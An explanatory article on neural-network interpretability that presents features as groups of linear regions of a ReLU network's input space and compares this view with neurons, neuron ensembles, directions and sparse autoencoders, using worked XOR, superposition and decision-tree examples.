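# Features of neural networks as regions of input space rather than as neurons

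## How a neural network divides its inputs into regions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each object the image might show. Many small components called neurons do the arithmetic. Training sets the numbers inside them automatically, so nobody decides in advance what any one part is for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, have to find that out afterwards. To do this, they need a unit of analysis, some part or aspect of the network to which they can attach a meaning such as "dog's nose" or "comma in a list". They call this unit a *feature*.

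Early work treated the single neuron as the unit of analysis. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now usually use a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A smaller body of research starts from regions of input space. A network of simple on/off neurons divides the space of its possible inputs into many flat-sided regions and applies one linear rule inside each. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a feature is a group of these regions. It is not yet known whether this is right, but the geometry behind it can be proved, mostly with school algebra.

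### From one neuron to many cuts

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds another number called the bias. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The neuron then applies a fixed rule, called the activation function, to this total. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). With ReLU, the neuron in the example outputs 0.87. If its bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the output would be 0. A neuron is *on* for an input when its total is positive, and *off* otherwise.

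A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same list of numbers. Their outputs form a new list, which goes to the next layer. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Without the ReLU step between layers, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Each possible input is a point with one coordinate per input number, and the set of all these points is the input space. This space is a plane if the input has two numbers, and it has 784 dimensions if the input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. A first-layer ReLU neuron switches between off and on where its total equals zero. With two input numbers, this boundary is the straight line w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b = 0. With three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat boundary that splits the space in two. The neuron is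 on only for inputs on one side of the boundary. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and the bias sets its position.

A layer of many neurons divides the same space with many hyperplanes. Two crossing lines cut a plane into four pieces, and three lines that cross pairwise at different points cut it into seven. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) uses the three-line case as its illustration. Three on/off neurons have eight combinations of states, but one of them never occurs because no point lies on the required side of all three lines.

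An input's *activation pattern* lists which neurons are on (1) and off (0) for that input. Black and colleagues call this a spline code. The set of inputs that share one pattern is a *linear region*, or polytope.

### Why later cuts bend

A neuron in the second layer also draws a flat boundary in the space of the first layer's outputs, but that boundary can bend in the input space. Within one first-layer region, each first-layer output is either zero or a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, so the second-layer neuron's total is also a fixed weighted sum of the inputs and its boundary is flat. At the edge of the region, a first-layer neuron switches on or off, which adds a term to the total or removes one, and the boundary continues at a different angle. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that these "bent hyperplanes" can bend only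 where they meet the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

*Deep ReLU Programming* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020) gives a three-neuron example that can be drawn by hand. The two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2), so their boundaries are the two diagonals of the plane. The second-layer neuron adds the two outputs and is on when the sum exceeds 1. In the right-hand quarter of the plane, both first-layer neurons are on and their outputs add up to 2·x1, so the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0.5. In the upper quarter, only the neuron computing ReLU(x1 + x2) is on, so the boundary is x1 + x2 = 1. In the lower quarter, only the other is on, and the boundary is x1 − x2 = 1. In the left-hand quarter, both are off and the sum is zero, so there is no boundary. The pieces join into a single line with kinks at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and together the three neurons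 divide the plane into seven regions.

A bent boundary can close into a ring or consist of separate pieces. In the illustration by Gaines and Bi, a later neuron's boundary crosses six of the seven first-layer regions and forms a ring around the seventh.

### One linear rule per region

Inside a region nothing switches. Each neuron that is off contributes zero, and each neuron that is on hands its total along unchanged. The whole network therefore collapses, for inputs in that region, into one set of weights plus a constant. This is the region's *local map*. (Strictly, a rule with a constant is affine, but most of the literature says linear.)

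*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute the network's local map at a given input. The method runs the input through the network, notes which neurons are off, replaces their weights with zeros, and multiplies the layers' weight matrices together. For a network with two hidden layers and no biases, the product is W₃·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁ in the notation of *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026). Each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix with that layer's part of the activation pattern on its diagonal. Biases only add a constant to the result. The weights of the local map are also the network's derivatives at that input, which some later methods start from.

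The same procedure gives the region's borders. Once the earlier neurons' states are fixed, "this neuron is on" and "that neuron is off" are linear inequalities in the input, and the region is where all of them hold. Each inequality holds on one side of a hyperplane, so the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick proved that regions are also convex for any other activation function made of straight pieces. A union of regions, such as the set of inputs where a given neuron is on, need not be convex. For example, the second-layer neuron in Hinz and van de Geer's network is on at (−10, 12) and at (−10, −12) but off halfway between them.

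Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which much of the literature does not. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, while a linear region is a connected area in which the network's slope does not jump. Two neighbouring activation regions can have the same local map, for instance when a whole later layer is off in both, and they then form a single linear region. For most settings of the weights, the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close, so treating the terms as interchangeable causes little error.

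Except in degenerate cases, two regions that share a face differ in the state of exactly one neuron. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. For a network that takes 784-pixel images, the average can be as high as 1,568. In their experiments, regions that contain data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones. The number of regions soon becomes too large to list, but moving from one region to the next takes little computation. With the pattern held fixed, one solves a linear equation for each neuron to find how far an input can move before that neuron switches, and takes the smallest answer. Hinz and van de Geer used this step to build an optimisation method.

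The description above is exact for networks with piecewise linear activation functions. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU, which activate a neuron gradually, without a sharp boundary. Black and colleagues think that "soft" regions might serve the same purpose in these models, but the proofs above do not cover them.

### Features, and features as sets of regions

The word "feature" commonly means either an internal component of a model, such as a neuron, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates these senses, using *vehicle* for the component that does the representing and *content* for what it represents. People who argue about neurons, directions and regions mostly agree about the contents but disagree about the vehicle.

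*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several structures that researchers treat as representing concepts: individual neurons, directions, entries in a dictionary of directions learned by a second network, and nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that causes some behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not choose among these. It defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in a model's activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to its presence or expression. A structure that merely correlates with a concept meets only the first condition, and several structures may meet both conditions for the same concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

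A *region-based feature* is a feature whose vehicle is a collection of regions. It is active for an input when the input falls in any of those regions. Black and colleagues use a narrower definition, "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations", which requires the regions to lie close together and have similar local maps.

The regions can be defined in the input space or in the activation space of a hidden layer. Activation space has one coordinate per neuron in the layer, so each point is one possible list of the layer's values. The layers that follow divide this space as if those values were the network's inputs. Starting from a late layer gives fewer regions because fewer neurons create boundaries.

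A researcher can trace a region of activation space back to a set of inputs. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) gives a procedure that undoes the layers one at a time, and shows that a flat-sided region in a later space corresponds to a union of flat-sided regions of input space. That union may have several separate parts. It may also be empty, because a hidden layer's outputs do not cover every point of its space. The same operation produces the bent hyperplanes, which *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines as the set of inputs that the earlier layers send to a flat hyperplane.

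### A network with five regions

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neural unit cannot compute it. Jurafsky and Martin present a small network that can, which they credit to Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). Goodfellow and colleagues' chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, also explains why a linear rule fails. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x1 is 0 and fall when x1 is 1. A linear rule cannot do both because it has only one coefficient for x2.

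Write s for x1 + x2. The network has two first-layer neurons and combines them into a score:

h1 = ReLU(s)
h2 = ReLU(s − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

The score y is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1,1). One more neuron, z = ReLU(y − 0.5), gives the output, which is positive only when y exceeds 0.5.

Every neuron here depends on the inputs only through s, so all the boundaries are parallel lines. (Trained networks almost never have exactly parallel boundaries; the example uses them so that s alone determines which region an input is in.) The neuron h1 switches at s = 0 and h2 at s = 1. Between s = 0 and s = 1, y equals s, and z turns on at s = 0.5. Above s = 1, y equals s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, and z turns off at s = 1.5. These four boundaries divide the input space into five regions.

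| Range of s | Pattern (h1, h2, z) | Score y | Output z | Weights of the local map on (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 0.5 | 100 | s | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 to 1 | 101 | s | s − 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| 1 to 1.5 | 111 | 2 − s | 1.5 − s | (−1, −1) |
| above 1.5 | 110 | 2 − s | 0 | (0, 0) |

The other three patterns cannot occur. For 010 or 011, s would have to exceed 1 without exceeding 0, and for 001 the score would have to exceed 0.5 while its inputs are zero. Sattelberg and colleagues found the same in a closely related network, where three parallel bands cover the plane and a fourth pattern cannot occur. The regions 000 and 100 illustrate the distinction that Hanin and Rolnick draw. The output is zero throughout both, so strictly they are a single linear region.

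The feature "exactly one input is on" is the pair of regions 101 and 111. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie exactly on the boundary between them, at s = 1, and count as 101 under the convention of Finkel and colleagues that a neuron is on only if its total is strictly positive. Exact binary inputs therefore never land in 111, but that region is needed for noisy ones. For example, (0.9, 0) falls in 101 and (1, 0.1) in 111, and in both cases one input is plainly on and the other is not. The weights determine only the band from s = 0.5 to s = 1.5 that the two regions cover, and the label comes from a person who has certain inputs in mind. The band also contains (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2), for which "exactly one input is on" makes little sense.

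Neither first-layer neuron picks out this feature. The neuron h1 is on in four of the five regions, including 110, where both inputs are on. The neuron h2 is on in only half of the feature, and it is also on in 110. Their activation values don't pick out the feature either, because h1 is larger for (1,1) than for (1,0), and h2 is zero for both (1,0) and (0,0).

An input's direction from the origin also does not determine whether the feature is present, because the input's size matters too. The points (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) all lie in the direction (1, 1), but their sums are 0.4, 1 and 2, so z is off for the first, on for the second and off for the third. One can still fairly defend the view that features are directions by looking one layer later. In the plane whose coordinates are h1 and h2, the score y is a direction with weights 1 and −2, and one threshold on y separates inputs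 with the feature from those without it.

In the plane of h1 and h2, z has one straight boundary, the line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5. The first layer sends inputs to only some points of this plane, and the boundary meets those points at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). These two points trace back to two separate lines of inputs, s = 0.5 and s = 1.5. The inputs where z is on form the band between these lines, which consists of the regions 101 and 111 and their shared border. The single point (1, 0) also traces back to a line of inputs, s = 1.

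So the neuron z is on in exactly the two regions of the feature, and the neuron and the set of regions describe the same thing. Every neuron in a ReLU network corresponds to a set of regions in this way, namely those whose patterns have a 1 in that neuron's place. We can often go from regions back to neurons as well. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every architecture has a range of weight settings for which the function alone determines the neurons, up to their order and scale. For those networks, the regions and their local maps contain all the information that the weights do, so the choice between the two descriptions depends on which one makes meanings easier to find.

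Sets of regions can represent far more features than individual neurons can. Five regions form 32 possible sets, counting the empty one, and the on and off states of the three neurons account for six of them. "Both inputs agree", the set containing regions 000 and 110, is a sensible feature, but this network has no neuron for it. With enough regions, some set will fit almost any label a researcher chooses, so researchers need a rule for which regions belong together.

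Black and colleagues suggest grouping regions that are close together and have similar local maps, but this rule fails on this network. Region 101 has two neighbours, 100 and 111, which each differ from it by one neuron, so nearness does not determine which one to include. Similarity of local maps favours 100, where the feature is absent, over 111, where it is present. The local map has weights (1, 1) in 101 and (−1, −1) in 111, because h2 enters the score with a weight of −2 and reverses the slope when it is active. The difference between these weights has a length of about 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for the difference between 101 and 100. The slopes in 101 and 111 would be opposed under other weights too, because XOR requires an output that rises and then falls.

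Black and colleagues allow for exceptions like this one, since they expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps only on average, and only if no neuron's weights are unusually large. Switching one neuron on or off usually changes little in a network with thousands of neurons, but here h2 is half of the first layer. The example therefore does not show how well their rule works on large networks. It does show that 101 and 111 are united by the output they lead to, a positive z, and that neither their position nor their slope would have revealed this.

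## Neurons, ensembles and directions as units of analysis

In the XOR network, neither the regions' positions nor their slopes showed which of them belonged together. Most researchers avoid this problem by starting from other units. A network is already divided into neurons, and automatic methods can find groups of neurons (ensembles) and directions. Each of these units has a serious argument in its favor, and researchers have tested them far more than they have tested regions.

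### Single neurons

In neuroscience, the *neuron doctrine* is the view that one should explain a nervous system through the responses of its individual cells. According to Black and colleagues, this view dominated for about a hundred years. It led to the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches, such as flies, and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Later studies found single cells that seem to represent abstract concepts.

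In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Their best-studied neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curves of a particular orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images generated to activate such a neuron contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. Straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. If one gradually rotates a curve, the neuron stops responding and the detector for the next orientation responds instead. The weights also support this interpretation. The connections from the previous layer are arranged along a curve, later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals, and weights set by hand to detect curves in this way largely reproduce the original behaviour. Olah and colleagues accept that something else might occasionally activate these neurons,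 but it would have to be rare or weak.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a mathematical reason to expect neurons to carry meanings. Some parts of a network have no activation function, such as the list of numbers that a language model assigns to each word. There, one can mix the coordinates in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights without changing the function the network computes, so the original coordinates are not special. ReLU prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The neurons' own axes therefore matter to the computation, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. They add that such a basis makes it possible for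 features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

Features often don't correspond to single neurons. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property that all three share. Black and colleagues describe neuron 233 of the layer inception5a. The images that activate it most strongly show dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Such polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

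### Groups of neurons

InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over many neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs. One has to look at several neurons together to find the car feature in that layer.

Neuroscientists call this kind of representation population coding, and they have found or proposed it in many parts of the brain, especially the motor cortex. A related idea is the neuronal ensemble, a group of neurons that fire together more often than they would by chance. On this view, the group's joint activity carries the information, and an observer may learn very little from a single neuron.

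*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) applies the idea to spiking neural networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, as biological neurons do. The main experiment used a network trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The researchers showed it 10,000 test images, four times each, and recorded whether each neuron fired. They defined a neuron's ensemble as all the neurons in the previous layer whose firing correlated with its own. To rule out chance, they shifted the records in time, measured the correlations again as a baseline, and kept only pairs whose original correlation was more than four standard deviations above that baseline. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the layer.

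A typical neuron stayed almost silent until between 5% and 16% of its ensemble fired at once. Above that threshold, its probability of firing rose steeply, roughly in the shape of a ReLU. The ensemble rarely passed the threshold, but when it did, the neuron's firing best matched the class of the image. Given how many members had fired, knowing which ones added little to the prediction of the neuron's firing. Counting members gives each a weight of 1, so this kind of ensemble behaves like a direction with equal weights, followed by a threshold.

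This result depends partly on training, not only on neurons adding up their inputs and firing above a threshold. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the neurons still worked in the same way, but the characteristic response disappeared. The evidence is still correlational, and an ensemble can include neurons with no direct connection to the one it predicts. The reported response curves also come from neurons selected because a ReLU fitted them well. Nobody has yet switched ensembles on or off to see what changes, which the researchers propose as the next step.

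Researchers also look for groups of neurons in language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found small sets of neurons that implement arithmetic heuristics, such as detecting whether a number in a sum falls within a certain range.

### Directions and superposition

A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with one weight equal to 1 and all the others 0. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent concepts as directions, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by its concept's strength. The best-known example uses lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen".

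Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for features in a neural network, because most of the network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a later neuron can read off a direction with its weights in a single step. Directions also let a network represent more features than it has neurons. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but a space of many dimensions has an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use these to store extra features and tolerate the resulting interference.

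Suppose a network stores five features in two numbers. Each feature has a direction in the plane, and the directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. When feature 1 is present at strength 1, the activation is the point one unit along direction 1. The next layer has one neuron per feature, which measures how far the activation lies along that feature's direction. Neuron 1 gets 1, neurons 2 and 5 get cos 72° = 0.31, and neurons 3 and 4 get cos 144° = −0.81. The nonzero values for neurons 2 to 5 are interference, because their features are absent. If every neuron then adds a bias of −0.4 and applies ReLU, only neuron 1 has a positive output.

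| Features present | Readings of neurons 1 to 5 | Outputs after bias and ReLU | On/off pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10000 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 0.91, 0.91, 0, 0, 0 | 11000 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.22, 0, 0, 0 | 01000 |

When features 1 and 2 are both present, the right two neurons turn on. When features 1 and 3 are both present, they partly cancel and their sum points along direction 2, so the output misses both and wrongly indicates feature 2. Five of the ten pairs fail like this, but the failures matter little if features are rare. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of inputs with at least one feature have more than one.

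Elhage and colleagues trained networks whose output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, the columns of W are their directions, and b holds the biases. With five features that were often present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarer, it stored more of them, which caused some interference. A version without the ReLU never did this, because it had no threshold to remove the interference.

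These networks were tiny and used artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature. The survey describes linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and it lists several kinds of representation that single directions describe poorly.

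### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

If a model stores its features in superposition, a researcher needs some way to recover the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that attempts this. It takes an activation x from the model and rebuilds it as

x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_F·d_F

where each d is a direction in a learned dictionary and each f is the strength of that feature. An SAE computes every f by applying ReLU to a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a bias. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. If the method works, a few directions out of a large dictionary account for each activation, and a person can label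 a direction by looking at the text that activates it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge.

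Scaling Monosemanticity tested whether the features its sparse autoencoders found in Claude 3 Sonnet were just individual neurons. For a random subset of features from the smallest autoencoder, the researchers computed the correlation with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They then had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and predict the activations of each on new text from its explanation. The predictions were significantly better for the features. In a separate manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

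In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with SAE features as units for analysing factual knowledge in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. For each fact, they set the most active units to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Removing SAE features cut it by about 85%, 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. They also had a language model predict each unit's activations. The correlation between predicted and true values was about 0.6 for features, four times the figure for neurons.

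A third experiment tested whether features and neurons respond only to the facts they are associated with. Chen and colleagues chose five relations, found the units associated with them, and fed the model sets of 2,591 facts in which the share from those relations rose from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose with the share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their activation changed little.

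The gap in the first experiment is partly due to where the researchers took the features from. Their best features came from the residual stream (the model's running total) after a whole layer, which contains far more information than that layer's neurons. Features taken from the neurons' activations had an effect about 10% smaller, but still about 1.7 times that of the neurons. Removing a feature also means replacing the activation with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which may cause some of the fall.

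### Where sparse autoencoders stand now

An SAE can find directions that people can label even if the model doesn't use them. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so several groups have asked whether SAEs at least help with practical tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page. They compared classifiers trained on a handful of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary methods trained on the raw activations. SAEs gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training ones, although the researchers had expected them to help most in these conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE classifier looked like the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but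 adding SAE classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered average performance.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples, was almost perfect. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 together could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team moved most of its effort away from SAE research, although it still found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

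These results count against SAEs more than against directions, because the linear probe that beat them is itself a direction. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe had combined many other concepts.

SAEs do worse on artificial data, where researchers can know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls SAEs a standard tool, but it lists persistent faults: some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some fail to activate on inputs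 they should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

The case for neurons has become stronger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the most important ones and replaced all the others with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right form, and replacing only those 200 with their averages removed almost all of it. SAE features performed about equally well. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the layer's output, in which the neurons' values have already been mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

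*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to imitate a whole layer using a few active features at a time. Across 13 transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies accounted for around half of all feature activity or more. The copies also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. But neurons did badly on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron did so in almost none.

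Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also help explain why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs so clearly. At its highest activations, a neuron was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature, but it was noticeably harder to interpret when sampled across its full range. Its weaker activations fell into several clusters of meaning. The transcoder features that copied neurons were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. Whether a neuron has one meaning can therefore depend on the threshold for calling it active.

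### Graded values and sets of inputs

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, a rule that gives one number for every possible input. Neurons and directions both fit this definition. Their values are graded, so an image can contain more or less of a feature, and defining them requires no threshold. An ensemble is a list of neurons, so it needs an additional rule to turn its members' activity into an answer about a particular input. A region is a set of inputs, so membership is all or nothing and depends on the neurons' thresholds.

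The five-feature network illustrates the difference. Each of its five output neurons turns on beyond a straight line 0.4 from the origin, and the five lines divide the plane into 16 regions. All the neurons are off in the central pentagon. Each side of the pentagon borders a triangle where exactly one neuron is on. The other ten regions lie beyond these triangles, five with two neighbouring neurons on and five with three.

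On the direction account, a point that moves outwards from the origin along direction 1 has more of feature 1. But as in the XOR network, it also crosses into new regions. The pattern is 00000 up to a distance of 0.4, then 10000 up to about 1.3, and then 11001, because the interference is then strong enough to turn on neurons 2 and 5. (Black and colleagues argue against directions using a similar effect in InceptionV1.) The region boundaries therefore show where the later neurons change state, but not how strong the feature is.

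In the same network, if the ensemble is neurons 1 and 2 and both must be on, this rule picks out three regions, with the patterns 11000, 11001 and 11100. The rule "at least two of the five neurons are on" picks out the ten outer regions. Specifying the state of all five neurons, including the ones that are off, picks out a single region. An ensemble's full on/off pattern therefore identifies a region, and looser rules about joint activity identify collections of regions. *Rare Events, Real Signals* uses a loose rule of this kind, a threshold of at least 5–16% of an ensemble firing. The proofs about flat-sided regions do not cover spiking neurons, which accumulate input over time, but the threshold still divides the images into two sets.

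Changing the thresholds can change the regions without changing the neurons or directions. If the bias in the five-feature network is −0.7 instead of −0.4, the point for features 1 and 3 together falls in region 00000 instead of 01000. This removes the false detection of feature 2, but a feature present alone at a strength of 0.5 no longer turns on its neuron.

A direction also defines a set of inputs once it has a threshold, such as the one applied by the ReLU in an SAE. This set always contains every input whose activations lie on one side of a hyperplane in activation space. Collections of regions can have other shapes, such as the triangle for 10000, or several separate pieces. This could matter for neuron 233 in InceptionV1, because the images that activate it most strongly include both dog noses and metal poles, and raising its threshold would not separate them. The full activation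 pattern also includes the states of other neurons, which may differ between noses and poles even when neuron 233 is equally active for both. A well-chosen direction might also separate them, so this example alone does not favour regions.

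## Small networks explained region by region

If a network is small enough, we can list every region that contains data, along with its local map. The list describes exactly what the network computes on those data without using a learned dictionary, so anything that remains hard to understand comes from the regions themselves.

To make the list, one runs each data point through the network and records its activation pattern. For each pattern that occurs, the method of Sattelberg and colleagues then gives the region's local map and inequalities. Each hidden neuron contributes at most one inequality, so a network with 12 hidden neurons needs at most 12 per region, however many layers it has.

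This procedure finds only the occupied regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, find the empty ones too. They start from a region inside a chosen box, cross each of its borders into the neighbouring regions, and repeat until they find no new ones. This search is practical only for small networks with few inputs.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, an early method of this kind. Its explanations had to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Most methods of the time guaranteed neither property, and some could give very different explanations for two images that looked the same and got the same prediction.

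OpenBox's explanations are exact because they come from the local map, where the input features with the largest weights dominate the decision. It guarantees consistent explanations for inputs in the same region, because they share one local map. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a border can still get different explanations, so the guarantee is useful only if many inputs share a region.

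### A decision tree that matches the network

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer determines the result. A ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree in which every question is whether a particular neuron is on.

The three-neuron network of Hinz and van de Geer, whose last neuron is on when ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) exceeds 1, makes a small example. The question at the top of the tree is whether x1 − x2 is positive, and the next is whether x1 + x2 is positive. The third depends on the answers so far:

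| x1 − x2 positive? | x1 + x2 positive? | Third question |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Does 2·x1 exceed 1? |
| yes | no | Does x1 − x2 exceed 1? |
| no | yes | Does x1 + x2 exceed 1? |
| no | no | None, because the last neuron is always off |

The tree has seven leaves, one for each region of the network, and each leaf holds a local map. For the point (2, 1), all three answers are yes, which leads to the leaf with the local map 2·x1 − 1, so the output is 3.

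Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present RENTT, an algorithm that converts a neural network into a decision tree. A complete tree can double in size with every neuron, so RENTT builds only the branches that at least one data point follows. In tests on nine data sets, each tree had the same accuracy or error as its network.

The trees varied enormously in size. Eight of the networks had two hidden layers, with eight and four neurons. The smallest of their trees had 39 nodes, for a network that computes the absolute value of a number, and the largest had 398, for a network that rates cars. The ninth network, which predicted the type of forest on a patch of land, had two hidden layers with 64 and 32 neurons. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every patch in the data.

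Even the small trees are hard to read, because each question can involve all the inputs. In the forest tree, a question compares a weighted sum of 54 measurements with a threshold. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees are too complex to interpret directly, so they summarise each leaf by its local map. They report each input's weight (its "effect") and the weight multiplied by the input's value (its "contribution").

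They then used these figures to check three popular methods that explain a network by probing it from outside. One, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around an input. Another, SHAP, estimates how much each input adds to the output, compared with a baseline of average inputs. For a network trained to compute 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, the local map correctly gave x1 an effect of 4. On the classification tasks, the results of all three methods differed from RENTT's contributions by 17 to 104 times the average size of the values.

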